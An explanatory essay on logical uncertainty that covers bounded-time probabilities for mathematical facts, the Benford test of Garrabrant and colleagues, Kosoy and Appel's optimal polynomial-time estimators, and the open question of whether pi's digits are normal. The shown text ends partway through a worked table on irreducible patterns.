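# Bounded-time probabilities for mathematical facts: the Benford test and optimal polynomial-time estimators

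## How can a settled mathematical question have a probability?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what the reasoner already knows, but which the reasoner hasn't had enough computing time to work out. Researchers who study it try to define a good guess for a *bounded observer*, a reasoner or algorithm limited to a stated amount of computation. Two papers give exact definitions. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test that a program passes if its probabilities approach the right value along a certain sequence of very hard sentences. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) defines efficient algorithms whose average error no other efficient algorithm can noticeably beat. Both lines of work have ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit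 in Berkeley, California.

Kosoy and Appel begin with a bet about the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829. A friend with no special gift for mental arithmetic claims that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. Whoever takes the bet wins ten units if the number is prime and loses one if it is composite, so the bet is worth taking when the probability that the number is prime is above 1/11, or about 9%.

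The prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, puts their density near n at about 1/ln n. Here ln n is about 15.85 and the density about 6.3%, too low for the bet. Some very cheap arithmetic changes that. The last digit is 9, so neither 2 nor 5 divides the number, and the digits add up to 37, which is not a multiple of 3. Every prime above 5 passes these three checks, while only 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of all whole numbers do. Among the numbers that pass, primes are therefore more common by a factor of 15/4:

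$$\frac{1}{\ln 7614829}\times 2\times\frac{3}{2}\times\frac{5}{4}\approx 0.237$$

Kosoy and Appel give 22% because they round 1/ln n to 0.06 before multiplying. Without the rounding, the figure is about 24%. Either figure justifies the bet, but the bet loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

The estimate changes as the guesser does more arithmetic, even though the number stays the same. Dividing by 7, 11 and 13 finds no factor and raises the estimate to about 33%. Continuing through every prime up to 269 would raise it to roughly 60%, and the next division would drop it to zero, because 271 is a factor. The rising estimates were still reasonable, because among numbers of this size that have no factor among the primes tried, about that share are prime.

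### Why ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1

On a frequentist reading, a probability is a long-run frequency, and 7614829 is prime either every time or never, so the probability that it is prime is 1 or 0. The Bayesian reading, on which a probability is a degree of confidence, allows only the same two answers. Its axioms require probability 1 for whatever follows logically from what the reasoner already accepts. The rules of arithmetic entail that 7614829 = 271 × 28099, so "composite" must get 1 and "prime" must get 0. Equivalently, if probability is weight spread over all the consistent ways things could be, "prime" gets no weight because the number is not prime in any of them. This assumes *logical omniscience*, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines as an agent's already knowing all consequences of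 its beliefs. Classical theory allows for uncertainty that comes from missing information, but no information is missing about whether the number on the licence plate is prime.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for subjective probability, raised the problem against his own theory in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). A person who must bet on a remote digit of pi can obey the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives a more practical example, in which a programmer must choose between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for one data set. Running both would settle which is faster but defeat the purpose of choosing. The programmer knows that quicksort is usually faster, but the axioms give no rule for using that knowledge.

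Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with possibility for a particular person. A proposition stays possible for someone until they know it is false, and they can know the premises of an argument without having drawn its conclusion. On this account, working something out changes a person's beliefs much as an observation does. The statistician I. J. Good called such a probability *dynamic*, because thinking can change it without new empirical evidence. In chess, one of Good's examples, the rules and the position on the board determine the result under perfect play, yet players sensibly judge a position promising and revise that judgement after more analysis.

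Haim Gaifman gave a more formal treatment in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He kept the probability axioms but applied them only to a limited set of sentences and to the deductions the reasoner can make among them. A provable sentence can then have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, as long as its proof lies outside those limits.

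Under these proposals, 22% is a permissible probability, but there is little reason to prefer it to others. Before anyone divides by 271, a person who gives the number on the plate a 90% chance of being prime can be just as coherent, in Hacking's sense, as one who gives it 22%, but the second is clearly the better guesser. Explaining why requires a standard of accuracy as well as one of consistency.

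### One sentence for ever, or an endless run of sentences

The older approach fixes a single sentence φ and gives the reasoner more and more time. If P_t(φ) is the probability after t steps, the aim is for P_t(φ) to converge as t grows. This is easy when φ has a proof or a disproof, because the reasoner can list all possible proofs and move to 1 or 0 when it finds one that proves or disproves φ. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the only hard cases are then sentences that are independent of the axioms, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor disprove them.

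No program can compute the limit itself. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine probabilities that assign 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. A formula defining these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, since the true sentences would be exactly those with probability 1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so these probabilities are not even definable in arithmetic, which is a far weaker requirement than being computable. If the requirement is based on provability instead of truth, the probabilities become definable but are still not computable, so even a faster computer could not achieve full omniscience.

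Convergence on single sentences is also a weak requirement in practice. A program that answers "90% prime" for every number until it has finished checking meets this requirement, but until then it would lose a lot of money betting at those odds on licence plate numbers.

The alternative is to judge quick answers. If a question belongs to a class whose members have been true 25% of the time, and there is no time for anything better, then Garrabrant and colleagues hold that the answer should be close to 0.25. Convergence of each separate sentence to 0 or 1 does nothing to secure this. They take the limit in another direction:

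$$\lim_{t\to\infty}P_t(\varphi)\quad\text{(one sentence, more and more time)}$$

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}M(s_n)\quad\text{(one program, further and further along a list)}$$

In the second line, s_n is the position of the list's nth sentence in a fixed numbering of all sentences, and M is a program that must answer within a time limit that depends on s_n. This is what "asymptotic" means in *asymptotic logical uncertainty*. The Benford test is a case of this in which the listed sentences are about the leading digits of enormous powers of 3.

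The list has to be infinite, and its sentences have to get harder. Garrabrant explained why in a forum post, *Asymptotic logical uncertainty introduction*, which MIRI quoted when it announced the 2015 paper. It is hard to prove anything about the quality of a program's guesses at one moment, and much easier to prove what happens if the program runs forever. But any program that searches through all proofs will eventually get each provable sentence right, so running it forever on one sentence doesn't test its guesses. As the time allowance grows, the sentences therefore have to get harder fast enough that the program always has to guess.

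Changing finitely many terms doesn't change a limit, so a program could give absurd answers to the first billion sentences and still pass the test. For the same reason, no asymptotic theorem guarantees that the 22% for one particular plate is reasonable.

Matching frequencies is also only part of good guessing. Probabilities should respect logical relations too, which MIRI treats as a separate property. The claims "this program outputs an even number" and "this program outputs an odd number" exclude each other, so their probabilities should sum to at most 1 even before anyone runs the program. When MIRI wrote, its researchers had one algorithm for each property and found the two hard to reconcile. Later in 2016, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues) described a single computable algorithm that gives every sentence a probability and refines it over time. The algorithm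 also learns patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the sentences, so one algorithm can work toward both properties.

Kosoy and Appel also avoid logical sentences altogether because bets on some of them might never be settled. Direct testing settles a bet on "7614829 is prime" within a time that can be calculated in advance. A bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" might never pay out, because no finite search can confirm it. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does.) ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Kosoy and Appel instead work with *distributional problems*, each of which combines a question about inputs with a probability distribution over inputs for each size.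 "Is this random seven-digit number prime?" is one such problem at a single size. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of the framework, stresses that an estimator of this kind assigns probabilities only to a whole family of questions at once.

The family supplies the frequencies that a single number lacks, but someone has to choose which family to use. The number on the plate is a seven-digit number, an odd seven-digit number and a multiple of 271, and the share of primes differs in each class. The pedestrian cannot use the last class to settle the question, because they cannot tell in the time available that the number belongs to it.

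### Measuring time and error

"In the time available" needs a definition that does not depend on who is doing the arithmetic. The usual one is *polynomial time*, which means that the running time stays below a fixed power of the input size. Size is measured by length, so 7614829 counts as 7 digits, or 23 bits. School multiplication of two k-digit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes around k² steps. Looking for a factor by trying every candidate up to the square root takes at most 2,759 trials for 7614829, but it is not polynomial time because every two extra digits multiply the work by ten.

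The plate example works for a pedestrian but not for polynomial-time algorithms in general, because Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved in 2002 that such an algorithm can decide primality exactly. A better example for these algorithms is the product of two large random primes, where the question is whether the smaller prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Nobody has published a polynomial-time method of factoring for ordinary computers, and the obvious guess for the probability of each remainder is a half.

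An algorithm is *uniform* if one fixed program handles inputs of every size with no outside information. Some theorems about estimators allow *advice*, a string that depends only on the input's size and that the algorithm is given without having to compute it. All 23-bit numbers, for example, share one advice string. A full table of answers for them would take millions of bits, so short advice cannot list the answers, but it can give a fact about all numbers of that size, such as the share that are prime. The advice need not be computable, so an algorithm with advice can exist even if nobody can write it down. MIRI compares such algorithms, roughly, to programs with infinitely long source code.

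Comparing algorithms also requires a definition of which differences are too small to matter. A function of the size k is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible, since it falls below even 1/k^100 once k reaches about 1,000, but 1/k² is not. This definition suits polynomial time because a negligible chance of error stays negligible after any polynomial number of repetitions.

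A natural first requirement is that statements given probability p should turn out true about a fraction p of the time. This is called *calibration*, and it is too weak alone. One guesser might give every number near 7614829 a 6.3% chance of being prime. Another might check for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, then give 0 to numbers divisible by any of them and 24% to the rest. Both are calibrated, but the second's guesses are more informative.

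The *Brier score* can tell them apart. It goes back to a Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who was trying to find an agreed scale for the goodness of weather forecasts. In the modern form that appears in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, it is the mean squared difference between forecasts f and outcomes o, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

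$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t-o_t)^2$$

Lower is better. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, and a forecaster who always gives heads the same probability. The expected scores for two possible forecasts are:

- Forecast 0.3: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21
- Forecast 0.5: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.075 + 0.175 = 0.25

In general, a forecast q for a coin of bias p has the expected score p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q = p, so a forecaster minimizes the expected score by stating the true frequency. A scoring rule with this property is *proper*. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference |f − o| instead of its square, then for a coin of bias 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 would have one of only 0.30. Kosoy and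 Appel add that squared error is the only rule that stays proper when the quantity to estimate is an arbitrary number instead of a yes or no.

The calibrated guesser who always says 6.3% scores about 0.059, and the one who checks small divisors scores about 0.048. A guesser who can run a full primality test scores 0. The coin's 0.21 is a property of the coin, and no amount of thought will lower it, but the best attainable score on primes depends on how much arithmetic the guesser can do. Kosoy and Appel therefore call an estimator optimal if no other polynomial-time algorithm has a mean squared error lower by more than a negligible amount.

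## What should a reasoner expect of the digits of pi?

Savage's bettor had to bet on a remote digit of pi. Suppose it is the 10^100th digit after the decimal point, and the bet pays out if that digit is 7. Nobody has computed this digit. The right probability seems to be one tenth, which makes the fair odds 9 to 1.

That answer rests on two claims. The first is that 7s make up about a tenth of the digits that far out. The second is that no calculation the bettor has time for can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than that. The equivalent of the second claim was false for the licence plate, since looking at the last digit changed the odds. Mathematicians have studied digit frequencies for more than a century but have proved very little about those of pi.

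### Normal numbers

A real number is *normal to base b* if every block of k digits turns up in its base-b expansion with limiting frequency b^(−k). If N(w, n) is the number of times the block w occurs among the first n digits, the condition is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{N(w,n)}{n}=b^{-k}\quad\text{for every block }w\text{ of length }k$$

In a number that is normal to base 10, the digit 7 appears one time in ten and the string 37 one time in a hundred, to use the examples from *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions* (Bailey and Crandall, 2000). A number that is normal to every base is *absolutely normal*.

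Émile Borel introduced the idea in 1909 and proved that almost every real number is absolutely normal, meaning that a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is absolutely normal with probability 1. The decimal digits of such a number behave like independent rolls of a fair ten-sided die, so by the law of large numbers any given block of digits appears with its proper frequency in the long run, with probability 1. The possible combinations of block and base can be put in a list, and the exceptions for each have probability zero, so all the exceptions together also have probability zero.

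Still, there are many exceptions. Every fraction is one, because its digits eventually repeat, and so is every number whose expansion contains no 7. We can't tell from Borel's theorem whether pi is an exception. It would be strange if it were, but pi is already atypical in one way, because a short program can print its digits and almost no real number has such a program.

Nobody has proved that pi or log 2 (the natural logarithm of 2) is normal to any base, or even that 7 occurs infinitely often in the decimal digits of pi. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that pi's *irrationality exponent* is 2. A number's irrationality exponent is the largest power ν (strictly, the supremum) for which infinitely many fractions p/q lie within 1/q^ν of the number (Cook 2026, *Irrationality exponent of π*). Almost all real numbers have exponent 2, so pi is typical in this respect. The result constrains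 pi's digits only weakly. A run of L zeros after digit n would put pi within 10^(−(n+L)) of a fraction with denominator 10^n, so for large n the run cannot be much longer than n. In random digits, the longest run of zeros among the first n places is only about log₁₀ n digits long.

The square root of 2 is *algebraic*, meaning that it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Borel conjectured that every irrational algebraic number is normal to every base. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2012), in *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π*, report that nobody has proved a single case. The strongest result they give for √2 is that its first N binary digits contain at least about √N ones, once N is large. For a trillion digits that is roughly a million ones, whereas normality would give about 500 billion. Progress can also be measured by how many different blocks of n digits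 occur in the expansion. In base b, a normal number contains all b^n of them, but *The exponent 1/4 in three complexity bounds* (2026) describes the known lower bounds for algebraic numbers as barely above linear in n.

At least one proof has been claimed for √2. In 2006 Richard Isaac argued that √s has equal shares of 0s and 1s in binary whenever s is a whole number but not a perfect square. His argument assumed that if two numbers ν and ν′ have the same binary digits from some point on, then the long-run upper frequency of 1s is the same in √ν as in √ν′. Stephan (2026), in *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false*, disproved this condition and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. For some ν, at most about a third of the binary digits of √ν are 1s, but adding 1/4 to ν gives a number whose square root has exactly half. Stephan's paper, dated 16 October, lists the question about √2 as open.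 A month earlier, *On Normality Preserving Operations* (2026) called normality for √2, e and pi "a formidable problem". No proof for pi, √2 or log 2 seems to have appeared since then, as of early December 2026.

### What trillions of digits can show

The digits of pi computed so far look as one would expect if pi is normal. Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, counted every block of one, two and three digits in about 22.46 trillion decimal digits and 18.65 trillion hexadecimal (base-16) digits. None of the 5,478 different blocks had a frequency more than four standard deviations from its expected value. For the digit 7, this means that its share of the decimal digits is within 0.00000025 of one tenth. Truly random digits would produce a deviation of more than four standard deviations in roughly three such surveys out of ten, so the absence of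 one here is unremarkable.

The technology outlet StorageReview set the current record at the end of 2025, computing 314 trillion decimal digits in about 102 days. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, used all of them as a source of random numbers. They split the digits into 22.4 trillion pairs of coordinates, treated each pair as a point in a unit square, and counted the points inside a quarter circle. For random points, the expected share inside is π/4. Their count gave π ≈ 3.14159313 ± 0.00000035, which is about 1.4 standard errors too high. Random points would miss by at least that much 17% of the time. They also tallied every seven-digit number in each of the 628 files that hold the digits and found no bias in those tallies.

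Razeto and Rossi stress that none of this is a proof. A fraction that matched pi for 314 trillion digits and then continued with zeros forever would pass all the same tests. The tests rule out a visible bias in the digits tested. Extending the conclusion to digit 10^100 is ordinary induction, supported by the lack of any known reason for the pattern to change.

Bailey and colleagues checked 15.9 trillion binary digits of pi and found that the counts of 0s and 1s differed by only 2.2 million, where a fair coin would typically give a difference of about 4 million. These counts are good evidence for normality. They then used a model of random arrivals to put the probability that pi is *not* normal at about 4 × 10^(−3064). That figure can be ignored, because it is really the chance, on a model that assumes normality, of the gaps they observed between successive 1s, and it is so small because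 the model fits badly. The model gives a gap of more than 42 places a chance of e^(−21), or one in 1.3 billion, while for a fair coin the chance is 2^(−42), or one in 4.4 trillion.

### Hypothesis A

Bailey and Crandall looked for a reason why the digits should be evenly spread. Their idea is easiest to see with log 2, which has the series

$$\log 2=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k\,2^k}$$

Multiplying by 2^n moves the binary point n places to the right, so the fractional part of 2^n log 2 consists of the digits from place n + 1 onwards. The terms of the series up to k = n contribute a number x_n that obeys a simple rule, in which "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part:

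$$x_0=0,\qquad x_n=\left(2x_{n-1}+\frac1n\right)\bmod 1$$

The sequence begins 0, 1/2, 1/3, 11/12, 1/30. The remaining terms of the series for log 2 add a correction that shrinks to zero as n grows, so log 2 is normal to base 2 exactly when the x_n are *equidistributed*, meaning every interval inside [0, 1) contains a share of them equal to its length.

Hypothesis A covers every rule of this type. Replace 2 by any base b ≥ 2, and 1/n by any ratio p(n)/q(n) of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, where q has the higher degree and is never zero at a positive whole number. According to the hypothesis, the sequence is then either equidistributed or closes in on finitely many points. Bailey and Crandall proved that it closes in on finitely many points only when the number behind it is rational. Since log 2 and pi are irrational, Hypothesis A would make both normal to base 2. For pi the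 rule is

$$x_n=\left(16x_{n-1}+\frac{120n^2-89n+16}{512n^4-1024n^3+712n^2-206n+21}\right)\bmod 1$$

and a proof that this one sequence is equidistributed would be enough.

Nobody has supplied such a proof. Bailey told Preuss, a writer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, that the work translates an unapproachable problem into a more tractable one about chaotic processes and does not establish normality. Hypothesis A would imply that pi is normal to base 2, and therefore to 4, 8, 16 and so on. Normality to base 2 does not guarantee normality to base 10, because Wolfgang Schmidt proved that, for two unrelated bases such as these, uncountably many numbers are normal to one and not to the other. Hypothesis A would therefore support a probability of one sixteenth for a hexadecimal digit of pi, but it would not help with the bet on a decimal 7.

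### Normal and easy to predict

Suppose someone proved tomorrow that pi is normal to base 10. The bettor still couldn't conclude that one tenth is the best estimate, and a number that David Champernowne proved normal to base 10 in 1933 shows why. Its decimal expansion is the whole numbers written one after another:

$$0.123456789101112131415\ldots$$

The millionth digit of Champernowne's constant, 0.123456789101112..., can be found in a minute with pencil and paper. The numbers with one to five digits fill the first 9 + 180 + 2,700 + 36,000 + 450,000 = 488,889 places, which leaves 511,111 places for six-digit numbers. Dividing by 6 gives 85,185 complete numbers with a remainder of 1, so the millionth digit is the first digit of 185,185, which is 1. The same arithmetic works for digit 10^100. Someone who gives each digit a one-tenth chance of being 7 gets a Brier score of about 0.09, and someone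 who does the division gets 0.

Champernowne built his number to be normal, but less contrived ones behave the same way. Bailey and Crandall, extending work by Richard Stoneham, proved that

$$\alpha_{2,3}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{3^k\,2^{3^k}}$$

is normal to base 2. As MathWorld (2001) reports, they also established that its 10^100th binary digit is 0. In *Random Generators and Normal Numbers* they found uncountably many normal numbers of related kinds.

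The digits of an absolutely normal number can also be quick to compute. In 2013 Verónica Becher, Pablo Heiber and Theodore Slaman gave an algorithm that generates an absolutely normal number, computing its first n digits in time only a little above n². *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) concludes that normality cannot be a good notion of randomness, because short algorithms generate normal numbers. Normality determines how often each digit occurs over the whole expansion, but not whether a quick calculation can find where it occurs. Tests of randomness for bounded observers address that second question.

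### The time it takes to find one digit

For pi the calculation exists too, but it is slow. In 1996 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula, now called the BBP formula, that gives hexadecimal digits of pi from any starting point without computing the earlier ones:

$$\pi=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{16^k}\left(\frac{4}{8k+1}-\frac{2}{8k+4}-\frac{1}{8k+5}-\frac{1}{8k+6}\right)$$

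Multiplying pi by 16^n and keeping only the fractional part gives the digits after place n. Each fraction in the terms up to k = n then has 16^(n−k) in its numerator, which can be huge. But only the remainder of that power on division by the denominator affects the fractional part, and repeated squaring finds the remainder in about log n steps without handling long numbers. The terms beyond k = n shrink so fast that a few are enough.

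With n = 1, the method is short enough to do by hand. In the k = 0 term, 16 leaves remainders 0, 0, 1 and 4 on division by 1, 4, 5 and 6, so the term contributes −1/5 − 4/6. Adding 1 to bring this between 0 and 1 gives 0.1333. The later terms contribute 0.1321, for a total of 0.2655. Multiplying the total by 16 gives about 4.25, so the second hexadecimal digit of pi after the point is 4.

Each term takes little computation, but there are about n of them. People have used this method to reach the quadrillionth binary digit of pi, according to Bailey and Crandall. Yee and Kondo, in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, used a formula of the same type to check their 2013 record. The full computation took 94 days, while the check, which needed only a few hexadecimal digits near the ten-trillionth place, took 46 hours.

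The running time is polynomial in n but not in the number of digits needed to write n. Ten trillion takes only 14 digits to write, and each extra digit makes the computation ten times longer, so a 20-digit position would take more than 5,000 years on Yee and Kondo's machine. Position 10^100 takes 101 digits to write and would need about 10^100 terms. Decimal digits are no easier, since nobody has found a formula of this kind for pi in base 10.

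A reasoner with time polynomial in n can therefore compute the digit and should answer with a probability of 0 or 1. A reasoner limited to time polynomial in the *length* of n cannot run any known method of computing the digit once n is large, so the best known answer is a probability of one tenth.

### What would make one tenth the best estimate

Kosoy and Appel's definition of an optimal estimator turns this into an exact conjecture. Pick n uniformly at random among the numbers with ℓ digits, and let X_n be 1 if digit n of pi is 7 and 0 otherwise. The conjecture is that for every algorithm A that runs in time polynomial in ℓ, there is a negligible function ε with

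$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(A(n)-X_n\right)^2\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{10}-X_n\right)^2\right]-\varepsilon(\ell)$$

In words, no efficient algorithm has a noticeably better Brier score than the constant answer one tenth.

Normality doesn't imply this, because the corresponding statement about Champernowne's number, which is normal, is false. The conjecture does imply that the share of 7s among ℓ-digit positions tends to one tenth, which would also follow from normality. If 7s made up at least 11% of those positions for infinitely many ℓ, for example, then always answering 11% would beat always answering 10%. Proving even that the share tends to one tenth is beyond current methods.

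A proof of the conjecture would also show that some problems a computer can solve in polynomial memory can't be solved in polynomial time. Complexity theorists expect this to be true but haven't proved it. Bailey and Crandall note that their procedure for computing digits of pi needs very little memory, and in principle the memory needed for digit n grows only with the number of digits in n. If every problem solvable in polynomial memory were also solvable in polynomial time, the digits of pi would be easy to find and the conjecture would be false.

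The main reason to believe the conjecture is that nobody has found a shortcut, and that reason deserves some caution. According to Preuss, mathematicians before 1996 did not believe that anyone could do what the BBP formula does. The series for α₂,₃ also looks much like the one for pi, but only its first 209 terms matter for the 10^100th binary digit because the exponents 3^k grow so quickly. Nobody has found a similar way to reduce pi's 10^100 terms or shown that none exists.

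## What does the Benford test ask of a predictor?

For the first digits of Garrabrant and colleagues' enormous powers of 3, the best guess comes from *Benford's law*, named after Frank Benford, which gives the frequency of each first digit d from 1 to 9 in many collections of numbers:

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac1d\right)$$

In a set of numbers that follows Benford's law, about 30.1% begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. The law has a short proof for powers of 3, but for street addresses or company accounts it is an observed regularity. Berger and Hill (2019) write in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* that there is no simple explanation of why it appears in so many places.

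### First digits of powers of 3

The number 3ⁿ begins with d when it lies between d·10^k and (d + 1)·10^k for some whole number k. After taking logarithms, k affects only the whole-number part, so the condition is about the fractional part, written here with braces:

$$\log_{10}d\;\le\;\{n\log_{10}3\}\;<\;\log_{10}(d+1)$$

For example, 9 × log₁₀ 3 is about 4.294. Its fractional part, 0.294, is below log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301, so 3⁹ begins with 1, and indeed 3⁹ = 19683.

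The number log₁₀ 3 is irrational. If it were a fraction a/b, then 3^b would equal 10^a, and an odd number would equal an even one. Hermann Weyl proved that the multiples of an irrational number are equidistributed modulo 1. The share of these multiples that falls in the interval for d, modulo 1, is therefore the interval's length, log₁₀(d + 1) − log₁₀ d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is Benford's law.

The first 20 powers of 3 have the first digits 3, 9, 2, 8, 2, 7, 2, 6, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 3. Six of them are 1s, and the law predicts 6.02.

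The first digits of the powers of 3 would make a poor test of guessing because they are easy to predict. A power that begins with 1 is always followed by one that begins with 3, 4 or 5. The digits also nearly repeat every 21 steps, since 3²¹ is about 1.046 × 10¹⁰. *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (He, Hildebrand et al., 2018) proves that only 6n + 3 different blocks of n consecutive first digits ever occur. That makes 63 blocks of ten digits, while independent random digits would eventually produce all 3.5 billion possible blocks. The first digit of 3ⁿ can also be found by calculating n·log₁₀ 3 to enough decimal places, which takes time polynomial in the number of digits in n.

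### Powers too large to compute

The number of decimal places needed grows with the length of the exponent, so a large enough exponent puts this calculation out of reach. Garrabrant and colleagues write their exponents in Donald Knuth's *up-arrow notation*, in which one arrow means an ordinary power and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

$$3\uparrow^1k=3^k,\qquad 3\uparrow^n1=3,\qquad 3\uparrow^nk=3\uparrow^{n-1}\left(3\uparrow^n(k-1)\right)$$

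The test uses the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, which begins:

- n = 1: 3³ = 27
- n = 2: 3↑↑3 = 3^(3³) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- n = 3: 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes in which each is the exponent of the one below

The first two terms begin with 2 and 7. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third. Even much smaller towers of threes are hard. According to Ripà (2026), in *Initial digit of the decimal expansion of the tetration 3^^n*, the tower of four threes begins with 1, and the first digit for five threes cannot currently be computed. Finding it would require knowing log₁₀ 3 to more than 3.6 trillion decimal places. The record for pi is 314 trillion places, so a determined effort might succeed. For six threes, the number of decimal places needed is itself about 3.6 trillion digits long.

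### The test and its time limits

Write φ_N for sentence number N of set theory, M(N) for the probability that a program M gives it, and s_n for the number of the sentence "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". M passes the *Benford test* if it keeps to a time limit and

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}M(s_n)=\log_{10}2\approx0.30103$$

MIRI quotes a parallel example from Garrabrant, in which the probability that the n↑↑↑↑n-th digit of pi is a 5 should converge to 1/10.

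The time limit involves two functions. The first, T(N), can be any increasing function between N and 3↑^k N, where k is fixed in advance. The second is

$$R(N)=T(N)\,N^4\log T(N)$$

and M must finish within a constant multiple of R(N) steps. The extra factor leaves room for Garrabrant and colleagues' own learning algorithm, which has to run many programs for T(N) steps each. With the smallest choice, T(N) = N, the limit is N⁵ log N. That is polynomial in N but exponential in the length of N, so it is already looser than polynomial time in the usual sense. With k = 2 the limit can be a tower of threes N levels high.

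Even so, once n is well past k, M doesn't have time to write 3↑ⁿ3 down, or to compute log₁₀ 3 precisely enough to find its first digit in the usual way. The sentence about 3↑ⁿ3 is short because it only has to name n, so in a natural numbering s_n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Meanwhile, the number of arrows in 3↑ⁿ3 grows with n, while k stays the same.

A program can trivially pass the test by hard-coding log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30103) as its answer to every sentence, with more decimal places as N grows. It needs no reasoning about powers of 3, and would pass even if half the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 began with 1. A program that worked out every first digit and answered 0 or 1 would fail, because its answers could not converge to log₁₀ 2. The test therefore makes sense only if no program can do much better than a constant guess in the time allowed.

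### The generalised test

The *generalised Benford test* covers many sequences to rule out hard-coding. For every *irreducible pattern* with probability p, the probabilities M assigns to the pattern's sentences must converge to p. Such a pattern is roughly a quickly recognisable set of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a coin with bias p.

No constant prediction is right for every irreducible pattern. If you repeatedly put "not not" in front of a provable sentence, all the resulting sentences are provable, and Garrabrant and colleagues note in their 2015 version that they form an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The same construction on a disprovable sentence gives an irreducible pattern with probability 0, so a program that always answers 0.30103 fails on both.

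An irreducible pattern is an infinite set S of sentence numbers with the following properties.

- ZFC proves or disproves every sentence in S.
- Some program can tell within T(N) steps whether N belongs to S.
- There is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3, if W accepts at least m members N of S within T(N) steps each, then

$$|r(m,W)-p|<\frac{c\,K(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt m}$$

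Here K(W) is the length of W in bits, and r(m, W) is the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that W accepts. W works like a betting strategy that selects which sentences to bet on. If "the first digit is a 1" were true only for even n, and for 60.2% of those, the overall frequency would still be 30.1%. But for a short W that accepted only even n, the frequency would be 60.2%, so S would not be an irreducible pattern.

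W's running time must be limited because otherwise W could search for a proof or disproof of each sentence and accept only the provable ones, and no pattern could have p strictly between 0 and 1. The factor K(W) accounts for programs that contain a list of true sentences and accept only those. A longer list makes a longer program, and the bound allows larger deviations for longer programs.

M gets R(N) steps, while W gets only T(N). If a set looked random to every W but M could compute its answers in fewer than R(N) steps, M would still have to answer p on it. To pass the generalised test, M must therefore give the best guess possible in time T(N), even when it has time to compute the answer.

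### Why the bound has a double logarithm

A real coin should pass the definition, and the *law of the iterated logarithm* determines how tight the bound can be. After m flips of a coin with bias p, the fraction of heads typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). Over an endless run of flips, larger deviations keep turning up. The law gives their exact size. With probability 1,

$$\limsup_{m\to\infty}\frac{|r(m)-p|}{\sqrt{\log\log m}/\sqrt m}=\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

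where r(m) is the fraction of heads so far and the logarithms are natural. For p = log₁₀ 2 the right-hand side is about 0.65. A bound of the form c/√m would be too strict, because a fair process would break it infinitely often whatever the value of c. (The definition starts at m = 3 because log log 2 is negative and has no real square root.)

That covers one W, but the definition needs a single c that works for every W, and there can be as many as 2^K programs of K bits. The 2015 version proves that a coin still passes with probability 1. In the proof, doubling the allowed deviation roughly squares the chance that a given program exceeds it. Since a K-bit program's allowance is proportional to K, its chance of exceeding that allowance is roughly ε^K, where ε shrinks as c grows. Once ε is well below one half, ε^K falls faster with K than the number of programs rises, and the total chance of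 failure goes to zero as c grows.

For example, take p = 0.30103 and a 100-bit program W. Suppose that 32% of the sentences W accepts are true, which deviates from p by about 0.019, and that this share persists as W accepts more sentences.

| Sentences accepted (m) | Deviation allowed if c = 0.01 | Smallest c that allows 32% |
|---|---|---|
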